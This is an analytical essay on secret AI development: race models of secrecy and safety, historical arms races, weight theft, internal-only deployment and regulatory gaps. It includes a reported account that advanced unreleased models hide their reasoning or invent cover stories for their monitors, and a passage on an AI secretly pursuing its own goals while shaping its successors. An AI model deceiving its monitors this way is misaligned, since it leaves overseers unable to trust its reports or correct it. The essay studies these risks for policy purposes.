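Surprisingly, the bitter rivals in the first column of figures can be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. If their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3 and each team knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk. If they know how close they are, the risk rises to 80%. But when the teams are far apart, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, knowing both cuts the risk from 60% to 30%, because the leader knows it has time to be careful. In the second column, where the teams are less hostile, knowing both capabilities is safer on average than knowing only one's own.

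### Adding a hidden team to the model

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams may not know how good their rivals are, but they always know they have rivals. If a project is covert, its rivals may not know it exists, which changes the result.

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leading team believes it has no rivals. It has no reason to hurry, so it chooses complete safety. A hidden team that can see the leader wins if it cuts its own safety level enough to close the gap between them.

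| How far behind the hidden team is | Risk if the leader knows about it | Risk if the leader does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% |
| More than 1 | 0% | 0% |

Secrecy reduces the risk when the teams are close, because it prevents a frantic race, but it is very dangerous when the hidden team is far behind. The hidden team can then win only by giving up nearly all its precautions, and the leader doesn't know that it should speed up to stay ahead. A small covert project competing with the big AI companies would probably be far behind, perhaps too far to win. If a halt had stopped those companies, the project would have no visible competitor and could be more careful, although it might still hurry to finish before investigators found it.

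The model leaves out much else that matters to covert projects. In it, nobody can steal a rival's methods, learn from its safety research or shut it down. Any working AI counts as a success for its owner, even if the owner uses it to stage a coup. Each team also chooses only once, so it can't slow down if it sees a rival slow down.

### What later models and history add

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so that the team with the highest score does not always win. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a team's chances, and teams that can see each other's capabilities become safer than teams that can't. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a team at least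 about a 65% chance of winning. The 2013 result therefore holds for races in which small leads nearly decide the outcome. AI may be such a race if self-improving systems can turn a short lead into a long one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples on both sides. In 1957, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. Soviet secrecy hid the true number, so the United States began racing to build its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite also started a race, while South Africa's secret nuclear bombs did not lead its rivals to build more. The examples illustrate the model but are too few to test it.

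Secrecy also affects whether competitors can stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. Faster information usually helps, but it can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait to see the other stop first.

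### Does secrecy help a project succeed?

Secrecy mostly makes a project less likely to succeed, because it keeps the project small and limits its access to staff and outside advice. In the forum discussion *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, one participant agrees that a secret intelligence explosion would be frightening but doubts that isolated groups could produce one, partly because they would face so much competition.

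Secrecy does help a project protect its model weights and algorithms. Players in the war games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) very often stole these from one another, and victims frequently discovered late in the game that their lead might be worthless. A project that thieves had never heard of would be harder to steal from. Secrecy would therefore also benefit everyone else, because a dangerous model would be less likely to spread to criminals or rival states. But a government can hide a project from its own citizens and still lose its secrets to a rival, as happened when Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

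The Manhattan Project was secret and built the first atomic bomb, but it had one of the largest research budgets in history, and the rival German programme had made little progress. The lesson for AI is probably not that secrecy gives a project an advantage, but that a government can overcome the disadvantages of secrecy if it is willing to spend enough.

### Is it harder to stop?

The evidence is strongest for the claim that covert projects are harder to stop. Anthropic obeyed the June order within a day, while Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and Biopreparat both lasted for years.

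A secret project is harder to find than a visible one, but may be easier to shut down once found, unless a powerful state is running it. A large AI company has lawyers, lobbyists, shareholders and perhaps a billion customers who would notice if its models disappeared. A government that wanted to close it permanently would face years of opposition, whereas few people would defend a criminal group's illegal data centre.

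### Known companies with unknown models

Secrecy is a matter of degree, because outsiders may know some facts about a project and not others.

| Project | Do outsiders know who runs it? | Do they know where it is? | Do they know what its best model can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's released model | Yes | Often | Fairly well |
| A company's unreleased model | Yes | Often | Only what the company or its staff reveal |
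| A classified project that a government has announced | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| A project whose existence is secret | No | No | No |

The unreleased models matter most at present. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November report on Axios. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released, and many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be released safely. Sources told Mills that the models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

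Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would keep them away from hackers and terrorists, but it would also make a known company more like a covert project, since customers and independent researchers could no longer find faults in its best systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because the OpenAI models involved had not been released. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

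In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their best systems to automate AI research, and perhaps to release less so that competitors learned less. An AI that secretly pursued its own goals could then help design its successors without anyone outside the company knowing the AI existed. They recommended testing for such behaviour before any internal use, restricting which employees could use the system, setting up a board to oversee it, and telling the relevant government agencies what the system could do.

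The law gives officials only partial information about the AI systems that companies use internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared European and American rules as they stood in January. California's law requires developers to report on the risks of internal use but not to hand over the underlying test results. New York's requires developers to register but not to disclose which systems they use internally. A proposed federal law would have let regulators act only when a company released a system to outsiders. Kwon and Casper add that companies can change internal systems continuously, so an assessment may be out of date soon after an official reads it.

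Hidden models also make it harder for companies to slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh examine two firms that see each other's models only after a delay. If the danger is great enough, both firms hold back however long the delay is, and if it is small, neither does. At levels of danger in between, they hold back only if the delay is short, because a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival can respond. For example, if safety research advances at half the speed at which a firm could develop AI, a firm that cheats during a one-year delay gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed development. Evaluators working inside both companies could shorten the delay without any public release.

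### Governments that keep a model to themselves

A government could also take over a known company's best model and let the public have a weaker one. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which this happens with a future model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The state keeps the full version for its security services and ministries, while Z.ai goes on releasing ordinary products. The project's owner and address are public throughout, but foreigners hear only rumours about the full version and have no proof that it is special until cyberattacks on poorly defended countries increase.

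The newsletter's writers disagreed about how likely this was. Three put it at 10%, 15% and 20%, and thought it more likely that the model would be released, either freely or after a period of restricted access. The fourth, who put it at 45%, pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects and argued that a model is in many ways easier to hide than a mine or factory, since satellite images show little of what happens inside a data centre.

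She thought that finding staff might be the main difficulty. China has few star AI researchers, and they know one another well. Many have worked abroad, so the security services might distrust them but have nobody else to recruit. Their colleagues might also notice if they disappeared from public view. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.
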